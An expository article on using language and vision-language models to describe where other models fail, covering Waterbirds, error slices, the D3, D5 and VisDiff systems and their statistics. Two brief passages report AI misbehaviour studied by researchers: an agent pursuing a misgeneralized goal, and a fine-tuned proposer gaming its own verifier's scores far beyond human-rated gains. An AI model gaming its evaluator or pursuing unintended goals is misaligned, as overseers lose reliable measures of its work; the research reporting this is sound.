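# Automated Auditing of Model Failures with Language Models and Vision-Language Models

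## What it means to describe a model's failures automatically

Automated auditing of model failures uses one AI model to describe, in ordinary language, the conditions under which another goes wrong. The audited model may classify images, generate them, answer questions or carry out tasks. The auditing model is a language model, which reads and writes text, or a vision-language model, which also takes in images. It produces a short statement that an engineer can act on, such as "the classifier mislabels waterbirds photographed on land" or "the detector misses stop signs in snow." *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) points out that a car company that learned about the stop signs before launch could collect more winter footage or keep the car out of snowy regions. If the statement is false, the company wastes its effort and may make the detector worse elsewhere.

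The examined model is the subject model, the examiner is the auditing model, and the statement is a failure description.

### The Waterbirds data

The field's stock example is a set of doctored photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their original pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird", and every other species "landbird". In the training images they gave 95% of the birds of each kind the matching background. That leaves four groups of very unequal size:

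| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The background is a spurious feature, an input property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A pelican in a forest is still a waterbird, but nothing in the training procedure makes a classifier ignore the background, which is large and easy to learn. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, until it labelled every training image correctly. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four groups.

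An error slice is a set of inputs that share a property and on which the subject model errs more often than elsewhere. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) writes the condition as e(S) ≫ e(X), where e is the error rate, X is all the images of one class and S is the part of X that lacks some attribute. In its experiments, e(S) must exceed e(X) by at least 10%. One of its examples involves chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, which often show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the tube, and it then misses the condition more often in patients without one. Text models also have error slices. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is poor at spotting toxic comments about one demographic group.

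### Why nobody notices

Sagawa and colleagues computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the score. A classifier could get every one of them wrong and still reach 98.8%. One that looked only at the background would reach 95%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, their classifier came close to that, with 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group.

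Most people test a model on data drawn at random from the same source as the training data, which weights each group by how common it is in that source. Balanced test data would expose the problem. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a classifier only on birds with matching backgrounds. When they scored it without the weighting, accuracy fell to 68.4%, with 33.4% on the worst group. But balancing the groups, or reporting the worst one, requires already knowing what the groups are.

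The obvious way to find out how a model fails is to examine its mistakes, but this is slow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a reliable list of error slices for object detectors and an image segmentation model for *GH-ESD*, a paper from Apple. Three senior researchers studied the errors and defined 42 slices, and annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them across some 12,000 images. That is more than seven minutes per image, though some of the time went to redrawing object outlines. Much of this work has to be repeated for a new model because it makes new errors.

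Reading is also unreliable, which is perhaps a more serious problem. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 computer science students batches of 20 images on which an object detector did badly and asked them to describe where it underperformed. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. When the batch was a random sample of mistakes, 35% of the descriptions were correct. This rose to 73% for batches from Domino, an algorithm that clusters similar errors. For batches from a rival algorithm it was 49%, too small a gain over random mistakes to rule out chance. For batches from the two algorithms, all three students who saw the same batch agreed on a description only a quarter of the time.

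### The tools

Most automated systems combine a handful of existing models.

A captioning model writes a sentence about an image. Running it on a folder of misclassified photographs produces text that a program or a language model can search for recurring words.

CLIP places images and texts in one vector space, so a program can compute how similar they are. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains that for each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. After training, the vector for "a bird in a bamboo forest" is close to the vectors for pictures of birds in bamboo forests.

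A visual question answering (VQA) model answers a written question about an image, such as whether the bird is standing on land. It is slower than CLIP but usually more exact. Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested their system with different models doing the matching. For each known error slice, they counted how many of the ten best-matching images belonged to it. SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, got 51% right and took a tenth of a second per thousand images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model answering yes or no, got 69% and took ten seconds. GPT-4o got 71% and took five minutes.

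A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description. An auditor can use one to create test cases missing from the data, such as a pelican among bamboo. In some audits, the text-to-image model is itself the subject model.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs, for instance by deciding whether two failure descriptions mean the same thing. *UDHRBench* (2026) reviews the research on such judges. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that strong models agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time but favoured answers based on their position and length. Later work found that judges were inconsistent when they graded the same input twice. Asking a judge to compare the same two answers again in reverse order exposes position bias, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses this check as part of its large test of judges.

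The models used to find failures are prone to the same failures themselves. Roder and Schweighofer tested models on Waterbirds without training them on it. CLIP scored 31.5% on its worst group, and Qwen3-VL, a far more capable vision-language model, scored 70.6% even when instructed to ignore the background. *SpurLens* (2025) reports significant gaps in every multimodal model it examined, but cautions that some errors may come from the odd look of pasted pictures. A model that confuses bird and background when naming the bird may well do the same when checking a description that mentions both.

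### Propose, then verify

In nearly every system, a proposer reads a few examples and suggests candidate descriptions, and a verifier then checks each candidate on many examples. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) divided the work this way in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* because their language model, GPT-3, could take in so little text at once that they showed it five samples from each of two collections.

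Today's models read far more, but proposing descriptions and checking them are still separate steps, because a proposer will produce plausible descriptions whether or not they are true. In the Apple work, the candidates included "very distant cars" and dumpsters that look like trucks. Both sound like things a detector would get wrong, but only the dumpster description passed the check, which tested whether errors became more frequent the better an image fitted the description.

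The simplest score a verifier can give a description is its validity, which is the fraction of one set of examples it is true of minus the fraction of the other. If "the bird is in a forest" is true of 80% of the misclassified waterbirds and 30% of the correctly classified ones, its validity is 0.5. When the verifier returns a graded score, a common measure is the AUC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with 0.5 as chance. A few of several hundred candidate descriptions will pass any test by luck, so careful researchers also limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

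### Precise, new, verifiable

A description may pass such a check and still be of little use. Three questions sort the useful ones from the rest.

A precise description picks out the failing inputs and no others. For the bird classifier, "birds outdoors" is too broad, and "waterbirds in bamboo" is too narrow because one of the two land background categories is broadleaf forest. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that extracts keywords from captions. The system produced both "forest" and "bamboo", and it is not obvious which an engineer should prefer. No description is perfectly precise here, because the classifier is right on 60% of the images in its worst group. Precision therefore has to mean that the described inputs fail more often, not that they always fail. When Zhong and colleagues graded descriptions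 by hand, they kept a separate level for those that are correlated with the right answer but mean something different, such as "people need shelter" when the right answer is "there is an earthquake".

The Waterbirds fault can't show whether an auditing model can discover something new, because it is a planted failure, one that researchers build into a subject model on purpose so that they know the right description. This makes scoring easy, but the auditing model may have had the answer too. Waterbirds has been in the literature since 2019, so it is quite possibly in language models' training data. Sometimes the prompt also reveals the answer, as in the Apple experiment, where the task description mentions that the birds were cut out and moved "onto different backgrounds". On their own benchmark of detector errors, Zhang and colleagues compared candidates that a language model wrote from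 the task description alone with candidates derived from the images. The first kind scored 0.62 on the ten-best-matches measure, the second scored 0.21, and the two together reached 0.73. Much of what looks like discovery on that benchmark is informed guessing. The guesses may be correct and useful, but an experienced engineer might have made them too.

A description must be verifiable, meaning that somebody can test it on held-out data (examples the proposer hasn't seen) or by changing the input and watching the output. Fitting the examples that suggested the description is weak evidence that it is correct. Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how many of the 20 images in a batch a description fitted and whether it was correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the images, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of the batches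 chosen by algorithms. This is probably because the algorithms select for errors. A batch may contain 15 failures on broccoli served on pizza even though the detector does well on hundreds of similar pictures outside the batch. Held-out data can also be scarce. The researchers excluded 44 of the study's 180 descriptions from the count because they had fewer than 15 matching images.

### Correlation and cause

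The bird example involves two questions about cause that are easy to confuse. The first is what determines the correct label in the world. The bird determines it, not the background, and the two are correlated in the training images only because Sagawa and colleagues arranged them that way.

The other question is whether the background causes the subject model's mistakes. A list of errors is not enough to answer it. If a classifier fails on waterbirds over land in unedited photographs, the land may be the cause, but birds on land may also stand in different poses, be partly hidden by grass or belong to other species. The description "fails on waterbirds over land" is true in all of these cases, while "fails because of the land" is true only in the first. An engineer who collects more pictures of forests will fix the fault only if the land is the cause.

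To test whether the background causes a failure, one changes only the background. For example, one can paste the same pelican onto a lake and then onto a forest. If the model's answer changes, the background caused the change. Pasting can itself affect the model, as *SpurLens* warns, so a fair comparison uses a pasted bird in both images. Roder and Schweighofer apply the same idea to training. Their system cuts out each bird, fills the hole left in the scene and recombines birds and scenes at random, so that the background no longer predicts the label. Starting from training images in which every background matched its bird, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.4% to about 92%. Their system also resizes, shifts and rotates the birds, so the gain doesn't measure the background's effect alone, but it is hard to explain unless the background was causing most of the errors.

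A model that acts can learn the wrong goal in much the same way. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, although both that goal and the intended one fitted its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a video-game agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right, often past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the concept to learning systems of any kind.

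## Comparing two collections of text: D3 and D5

The propose-and-verify procedure began as a way of comparing two collections of text. In 2022 Zhong and colleagues built D3 (short for "describing distributional differences"), a system that takes two collections and returns short statements that fit one better than the other. An auditor can use it to compare the inputs a subject model gets wrong with those it gets right, and any difference is a candidate failure description. Comparing two classes of a training set can expose spurious features before anyone trains a model on the data.

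### How D3 works

Call the collections D₀ and D₁, and let s be a description such as "is positive". The function h(x₁, x₀) equals 1 if most crowdworkers consider text x₁ more s than text x₀, and 0 otherwise. The score of a description is its classification accuracy:

CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)], with x₀ drawn from D₀ and x₁ from D₁

A description's score is the share of random pairs, one text from each collection, in which the text from D₁ fits the description better. The best description is the one with the highest score, but there are too many possible sentences to try them all, and paying people to judge thousands of pairs for each is expensive. D3 therefore uses a proposer, and a verifier in place of crowdworkers.

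The method first looks for texts that clearly show the difference between the two collections, because collections usually overlap and a handful of random texts may not show it. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a fairly small language model, to predict which collection a text came from, then ranked the texts by the model's confidence. Some prompts use only the top 5% of texts, some use the top 20%, and some draw on all of them.

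GPT-3 is then given five texts from each side and completes the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1…". Without constraints, it tends to make two claims in one answer, for instance that one group is more positive while the other is ungrammatical, so the researchers blocked the word "group" and cut each answer at the first comma or full stop. They made ten random draws at each of the three confidence levels and generated two completions per draw, which gave 60 candidates.

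The verifier is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It is given one text from each collection and answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?", then answers again with the texts swapped. A pair scores 1 if the answer is yes only before the swap, 0 if it is yes only after the swap, and 0.5 if the answers match. A verifier that always answered yes would give every description 0.5. D3 averages the scores over 400 random pairs and returns the five best descriptions.

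Neither model had been trained for this task, so the researchers created training data. They collected 302 descriptions, had GPT-3 write texts to fit them, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that didn't fit. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to recover a description from five texts that fit it and five that don't, and fine-tuned UnifiedQA to tell which of two texts fits a description.

### The 54-task test

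Zhong and colleagues tested D3 on 54 existing binary text classification tasks, each with a human description of the positive class. For each task, they compared D3's five descriptions with the human one, without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The table counts a task as a close match if at least one of the five had the same or nearly the same meaning as the human description, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports".

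| Proposer | Verifier | Close match in top five | Close match in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) | No | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-3 (13 billion) | Yes | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-3 (13 billion), fine-tuned | Yes | 33 | 24 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), fine-tuned | Yes | 41 | 32 |

Without fine-tuning or a verifier, the system produces very few matches. Adding only the verifier quadruples the number, which means that GPT-3 often wrote a good description but also wrote many bad ones. Fine-tuning the proposer as well nearly doubles the count again. Memorisation of the 302 training descriptions can't fully explain this gain, since a control that could only choose from them matched on 10 tasks.

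The researchers never ran a fine-tuned proposer without the verifier, so it is unclear from the table how much the verifier adds once the proposer is good. They mention only that the verifier still helped remove descriptions that were unrelated or focused on a single text.

The last column shows that the verifier also makes mistakes. On 9 of the 41 tasks that the best system solved, the description the verifier ranked first was not a close match. Even with the human description, the verifier's accuracy at telling the two classes apart was well below 1. On some tasks, the verifier had no good description to rank. For questions that ask about an entity, for example, the best of the five was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

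The 54-task test also gives low grades to some correct descriptions. Researchers often use the SUBJ dataset to test whether a model can tell subjective from objective sentences. D3 described the objective class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the subjective class as quotes from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues checked the 2004 paper that introduced SUBJ and found that its sentences did come from plot summaries and film reviews. D3's account of the data was better than the accepted one, but such descriptions got the lowest grade because they did not match the human annotation.

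### Shortcuts in the data

D3 also found two spurious features. The first was in MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs used to train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The researchers gave D3 only the second sentence of each pair, which should reveal little about the right answer. D3 described the second sentences from contradictory pairs as "contains a negative statement". Some models trained on MNLI predict a contradiction whenever the second sentence contains "not" or "never", regardless of the first sentence. Other researchers had already reported this problem in 2018.

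The second was in a set of text messages for training spam filters, where D3 generated the description that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". That describes the data, but a filter trained on it might not use links. Zhong and colleagues checked this with a filter that was 99% accurate on messages like those it had trained on. They gave it ten messages about their own research, all containing links, and it marked all ten as spam. Once they removed the links, it marked none as spam. Ten messages is a small sample, but only the links had changed, so the links caused the errors. The finding came mostly from the much larger proposer, since the verifier was worse at spotting a hyperlink than a simple rule would be.

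In another trial, D3 and one of the researchers each described ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences. D3's descriptions had an average classification accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the researcher's. But he had read only 20 sentences per cluster. He also picked the best of D3's five descriptions for the comparison, so the 0.80 depends partly on his judgment.

### D5: telling the system what to look for

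D3 searches for any difference between two collections, but a user normally has a particular question in mind. Someone comparing high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn about writing style would learn nothing from the true statement that the first group "achieves higher scores". *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced D5, which takes the user's goal as an extra input. For example, the goal might be "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B", with patients' reports on each drug as the two collections.

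D5 scores a description h by its validity:

V(h) = E[T(h, x) for x in collection A] − E[T(h, x) for x in collection B]

T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of the text x, averaged over three crowdworkers. People now judge one text at a time, so GPT-3 rewrites comparative descriptions to fit a single text, such as changing "is more likely to include slang" to "includes slang". For simple yes-or-no properties, judging single texts instead of pairs changes little, because CA = (1 + V)/2 if ties count as half. A validity of 0.2 then means sorting 60% of pairs correctly.

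The proposer, a later version of GPT-3, receives the goal and up to 25 texts from each collection. The researchers balance these texts so that no single word is much more common in one collection's texts, which discourages trivial answers about word use. They again gather 60 candidates. The verifier is Flan-T5, an open language model that they fine-tuned on 3,138 crowdworker judgements, and its estimate of V is called V′. D5 runs a t-test on the verifier's scores for the two collections and discards every candidate with a p-value above 0.001.

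To test whether the goal helps, Zhong and colleagues built SynD5, a set of 300 artificial problems with known answers. In a typical problem, one collection is entirely in English and the other entirely in French. Between 60% and 100% of the English texts are about sports, and the same share of the French texts are about art. The user asks about topic, so "is in English" is a distractor, true but irrelevant. Each version of the system gave one answer per problem, and an LLM judged whether it meant the same as the correct one.

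| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

Some gain from the goal is built into the test, since a system without it can't know which difference the user wants. The gain also depends on how strict the judge is. When answers that were only similar also counted as correct, GPT-4 with the verifier scored 53% with the goal and 43% without. The verifier's contribution depends less on the judge's strictness. Under the looser rule, adding it still raised GPT-4's score with the goal from 24% to 53%.

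OpenD5, the companion dataset, has 675 real problems with no answer key. The researchers spent nine months collecting them from business, politics, the arts, health and machine learning. The 131 machine learning problems include comparisons of inputs that one model gets right and another gets wrong. On a sample of 100 problems, three of the researchers rated the proposer's descriptions without knowing which prompts had included the goal. They judged 79% of the descriptions directly relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it did not. On a scale from 0 to 2, crowdworkers gave average ratings of 1.56 with the goal and 1.44 without it, a much smaller difference than between the researchers' averages of 1.68 and 1.20.

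### Chance findings and the validation split

Testing descriptions on the same texts that suggested them undermines D5's t-test. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. This interpretation requires that the description be chosen before anyone looks at the data, but D5's proposer bases its descriptions on that data.

Suppose each collection contains 50 texts from the same source, so there is no real difference to find. If half of all texts from that source have some property, 34 texts in one collection and only 16 in the other might have it by chance, a gap large enough to pass the test at 0.001. This is very unlikely for any one property, but texts have many thousands of properties, and a proposer searching for differences will pick out the ones with large gaps. When the verifier counts the same 100 texts, it finds the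 same chance gap. The strict threshold doesn't solve this because it doesn't account for all the properties the proposer passed over.

Statisticians call this double dipping. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) repeatedly simulated a set of noisy measurements with equal true values, picked the largest measurement each time, and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time.

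D5 avoids this problem by dividing each collection into an exploration split and a validation split. The system generates descriptions from the exploration split only, and the researchers test them on the validation split. Because the descriptions are fixed before that test, an ordinary statistical test is sound. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this works however the descriptions were chosen, even by informal browsing. The method therefore works with GPT-3, although nobody can write down the rule by which it picks descriptions.

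Splitting the data leaves only half of it for the test, so an error slice as small as the 56 waterbirds on land would provide 28 test examples. The halves must also be independent. Some collections in OpenD5 are speeches cut into paragraphs, and if paragraphs from one speech end up in both halves, the test half is not entirely new data.

Double dipping probably did little harm in D5. Its collections average 17,000 texts, and most of its published findings have p-values on the exploration split below 10⁻²⁵, far too small to be explained by chance. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, the problem also nearly vanished when the real differences were large. Double dipping matters most when a collection is small, as the set of a good model's errors usually is.

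### What D5 found

D5 produced 3,296 descriptions on OpenD5, and Zhong and colleagues could afford to have people check 21. They picked these by hand, partly because they were likely to pass with fewer than 200 texts, and spent about $1,500 on crowdworkers. After correcting for running many tests, they kept 13. Because they chose promising candidates, this pass rate is a poor guide to how many of the other 3,275 would hold up.

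Two of the 13 concern the errors of language models. In one comparison, the researchers trained one model on MNLI and another on SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, and collected the MNLI examples that only one of the two models got right. D5 reported that one group more often "has an informal tone", with a validity of 0.08. The paper says this was the group that the SNLI model got right, but suggests that it was more informal because MNLI's greater variety made the MNLI model better at informal language. That explanation would put the informal texts in the other group, so one of the two statements must be a mistake.

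The other finding is more convincing. Two models, one of them a small version of GPT-3, classified statements as supporting or undermining a claim. The undermining statements that only GPT-3 got wrong were more often "positive or uplifting" in language than those that only the other model got wrong (validity 0.12). Zhong and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 treated "undermining" as "negative in tone". They don't report testing this, which they could have done by rewriting the same statements in a more negative tone.

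These validities are low, and the verifier's estimates were about two to three times as high. It overrated all 13 descriptions, with an average V′ of 0.29 against an average V of 0.12. With collections this large, chance can explain only a little of the gap. Most of it must come from Flan-T5 and the crowdworkers disagreeing about which texts fit a description. A validation split does not fix this, because a verifier that misapplies a description will misapply it to new texts too. V′ was better for ranking the descriptions, and its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.71.

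### Training on the verifier's scores

The gap between V′ and V matters more when a model is trained to raise V′. Zhong and colleagues tried this on a small scale, reasoning that checking a description is easier than writing one. They gave 30,000 small problems to Flan-T5, which had to describe in each how four texts from one cluster differ from four texts from another. The model wrote eight descriptions per problem and scored them itself, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones.

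On problems from collections the model had not trained on, its own average rating, V′, rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the average crowdworker rating, V, rose from 0.07 to 0.10. The gain in V is statistically significant (p = 0.02), so the training did improve the descriptions, but it is only a fifth of the gain in V′. The rest probably came from the model learning to write descriptions that it would itself mark as true. Training any proposer against an automatic verifier will probably produce a similar gap, which would go unnoticed without human ratings.

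### Finding the difference before naming it

In both D3 and D5, the proposer generates candidate differences from at most a few dozen texts, so it misses any difference that doesn't show up in them. Later systems search the whole collection numerically and use a language model to describe the result.

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents each text as a vector and uses gradient descent to find directions that fit the data. A language model then reads texts sorted along each direction and suggests what they have in common. The resulting descriptions explain the data together, whereas D5 treats each description separately and often produces the same one in different words. One application was finding the kinds of query on which one language model does better than another.

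Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each text's vector with a few active features out of many. These features often correspond to recognisable ideas. A regression selects the features that predict the outcome of interest, and GPT-4o names each one after comparing texts in which it is strong with texts in which it is weak. The researchers applied the method to news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, and tested 20 descriptions per dataset on held-out data. Of the 60 descriptions, 45 were significant, compared with 24 for the 2024 method and 20 for a system that prompts a language model with examples directly. On the speeches, the method cost $1.29, compared with about $70 for the 2024 method.

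The advantage of sparse autoencoder features may depend on the comparison. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they beat plain language-model methods when several models' outputs were compared at once, but otherwise did about equally well.

D5 could test only 21 descriptions on held-out data, but testing all of them is now practical because a language model does the annotating. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) counts a hypothesis as statistically valid only if it passes such a test. Most of these tests have no human raters, so they guard against chance results but don't catch the annotating model's misreadings.

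## Comparing two sets of images: VisDiff

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the D3 procedure from text to images. Its system, VisDiff, takes two sets of images, A and B, and returns short descriptions that are more often true of images in A than of images in B.

### How VisDiff works

VisDiff draws 20 random images from each set. The captioning model BLIP-2 writes a sentence about each one, and GPT-4 uses only these 40 captions to list ten concepts that seem more common in set A. The system does this three times with fresh samples, which gives 30 candidates.

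The verifier, CLIP, computes the cosine similarity between a description and every image in both sets, and the description's score is the AUC of those similarities. This is D3's classification accuracy, with CLIP instead of crowdworkers. VisDiff then runs a t-test on the similarities and discards any description with a p-value above 0.05.

That filter is weak. With 30 candidates, a threshold of 0.05 lets one or two through by chance even when the sets don't differ. D5 used a stricter threshold of 0.001. VisDiff also has no validation split, so CLIP scores each description partly on the images used to generate it. In a set of 100 images, the three draws of 20 used to generate descriptions cover about half.

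### VisDiffBench

To test the system, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote two contrasting phrases and the researchers downloaded the top 100 Bing results for each phrase. Of these pairs, 50 are easy (such as dogs versus cats playing in a park), 50 are medium (such as SUVs versus sedans on a road) and 50 are hard (such as people practising yoga versus meditating in the mountains). The other 37 compare ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, with images in one style or setting, such as sketches or scenes at dusk.

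GPT-4 grades each answer as a match (1), a partial match (0.5) or a miss (0), and its grades agree fairly well with people's. The accuracies below are averages of these grades. GPT-4 also wrote most of the correct answers and proposed the candidates, which may make the benchmark easier for VisDiff than one written by people. However, some of the hard differences are barely visible, such as the one between a glass of Merlot and a glass of Cabernet Sauvignon.

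Human annotators also wrote down the differences they noticed, and one of these matched the official answer 76% of the time. VisDiff's first answer averages about 75% over the same 187 pairs, so it is roughly as good as a person here, although the half marks make the comparison imprecise.

### Captions or pictures

Dunlap and colleagues tried two other ways of proposing descriptions. The first arranges the 40 images into a single grid image and gives it to a vision-language model. They tried this with LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The second averages the BLIP-2 vectors within each sample, subtracts one average from the other and has BLIP-2 turn the difference into words.

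They also tried two other verifiers. One uses LLaVA-1.5 to check whether each image contains the thing described. The other uses Vicuna-1.5, a language model, to check this from the image's caption. Each cell of the table gives two accuracies in percent, first for the top answer and then for the best of the top five.

| Proposer | Verifier | Style and setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
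| Captions, GPT-4 | CLIP | 78 / 96 | 88 / 99 | 75 / 86 | 61 / 80 |
| Image grid, GPT-4V | CLIP | 86 / 92 | 95 / 100 | 75 / 87 | 57 / 74 |
| Image grid, LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 27 / 39 | 71 / 81 | 39 / 49 | 28 / 43 |
| Subtracted vectors, BLIP-2 | CLIP | 68 / 85 | 48 / 69 | 13 / 33 | 12 / 23 |
| Captions, GPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | 78 / 88 | 78 / 99 | 58 / 80 | 38 / 62 |
| Captions, GPT-4 | Vicuna-1.5 | 42 / 70 | 60 / 92 | 49 / 77 | 31 / 61 |

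Subtraction works tolerably when one set has something the other lacks. For example, a clip-art picture minus a picture leaves "clip art". Subtraction fails on most of the other pairs because "cat" minus "dog" doesn't mean anything.

GPT-4V gave better first answers than the caption-based method on the easy pairs and on style and setting. It fell behind only on the hard pairs, probably because shrinking 40 images into one grid destroys small details. Captions lose details too, but Dunlap and colleagues think GPT-4's stronger reasoning over text makes up for it. They write that captions won by a large margin, which is true against LLaVA-1.5 but not against GPT-4V. The four-point gap on the hard pairs amounts to two pairs out of 50, and VisDiff's own score on those pairs was 63% in another experiment. Using captions was also cheaper.

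The choice of captioning model mattered more than that. LLaVA-1.5's captions were almost ten times as long as BLIP-2's, and using them lowered the first answer's accuracy on the hard pairs from 61% to 51%.

Without a verifier, GPT-4's first candidate scored 54% on the hard pairs. Ranking the candidates with CLIP raised the top answer's score to 61%, but ranking them with LLaVA-1.5 lowered it to 38%, and with Vicuna-1.5 to 31%. Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its graded scores, which separate candidates that would get the same yes-or-no answer. CLIP is also much faster, because it processes each image only once, however many candidates there are. Its accuracy advantage may not hold against newer models, since in the later tests at Apple, vision-language models matched images to descriptions more accurately than a relative of CLIP did.

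### Mixed sets and rare differences

The sets in VisDiffBench are unusually clean, so Dunlap and colleagues made them messier by swapping some images between A and B. They called the remaining difference purity. At 100% purity, no images are swapped. At 0%, half of each set is swapped, which makes the two sets statistically the same. At 40%, a set of dogs becomes 70% dogs and 30% cats, and a set of cats becomes the reverse. At that level, the accuracy of the first answer on the hard pairs fell from 63% to 49%.

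Purity equals the validity of the right description, which here is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. That is still a large difference compared with D5, where the 13 descriptions that passed human checking had an average validity of 0.12.

In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tested VisDiff on rarer differences. In one pair of sets, both contain photographs of dogs, but a few dogs in one set are with surfboards and a few in the other are with motorcycles. The distinguishing images make up about 5% to 50% of a set. VisDiff's answers had an average similarity of 0.30 to the correct word, compared with 0.55 for their own method, which compares sparse autoencoder features across all the images. In five of the six object categories, VisDiff did worse as the difference became rarer. It also took 5.4 hours, compared with 0.96 hours for their method.

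The similarity measure probably favours methods that answer in single words, as Flora and colleagues' method does. But they also tried a variant that captions images and has a language model compare the captions, much as VisDiff does. It scored 0.47, and its main difference from VisDiff was that it picked the ten most distinctive images from each set instead of sampling at random. D3 included a similar selection step, but VisDiff left it out. If VisDiff samples 20 images at random from a set in which 5% show the difference, on average only one of the images it captions will show it.

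### What VisDiff found in other models

Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare CLIP with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. CLIP was 72% accurate without training on ImageNet, compared with 75% for ResNet-50, which was trained on it. They took the 100 classes on which CLIP's lead was largest and compared the images that only CLIP got right with the rest. The top description was of ordinary things photographed from close up, followed by visible brand names and product labels, and then by people handling or using something. The descriptions were more concrete within single classes. For example, CLIP recognised 96% of tobacco shops and ResNet-50 only 50%, and the images that only CLIP got right more often showed a sign hanging from the building.

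The first two descriptions match earlier findings that CLIP handles unusual angles well and is sensitive to writing, even labelling an apple an iPod if someone sticks that word on it. Dunlap and colleagues rely on this agreement and did not test the descriptions directly, for example by blanking out the shop signs to see whether CLIP's predictions changed. The verifier was also a CLIP model, so it may be most sensitive to the same features as the model under study.

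The researchers did test the description about people, but only on ResNets. VisDiff had also compared images that two ResNets both got wrong with those they got right, and people again featured in the top descriptions. The researchers used an object detector to separate images with and without people, in classes with similar numbers of each. ResNet-50 was 67.2% accurate on images with people and 70.0% on those without, while ResNet-101 scored 68.8% and 72.3%. The description is correct, but the gap is well short of the 10% that LADDER requires of an error slice. The gap also doesn't establish that people cause the errors, since images with people may be more cluttered.

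The comparison of two image generators, Stable Diffusion versions 1 and 2, is better evidence. Both models received the same prompts, so any consistent difference comes from the models. VisDiff reported that version 2 produced more vibrant, contrasting colours and more pictures with frames or borders. This time the researchers used fresh data, generating descriptions from one collection of prompts and scoring them on another. The AUC for "vibrant colors" was 0.72 on the first collection and 0.70 on the second.

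They then measured both properties without CLIP. Version 2's average colour saturation was only 2% higher on the first collection and 5% higher on the second, which seems too little to account for an AUC of 0.7. Contrast may explain the rest, but they did not measure it. To check for frames, they ran an edge detector that looked for long, straight white lines, and it found them in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's. Nobody had reported the frames before, so this is the clearest case of VisDiff discovering something new about a model and a simple program confirming it.

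A third finding concerns ImageNetV2, a later copy of ImageNet on which classifiers lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy for reasons that were unclear. VisDiff's top description of the newer images was "photos taken from Instagram". These images were uploaded later than ImageNet's, from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly. The paper presents the idea that the Instagram style lowers accuracy only as a conjecture.

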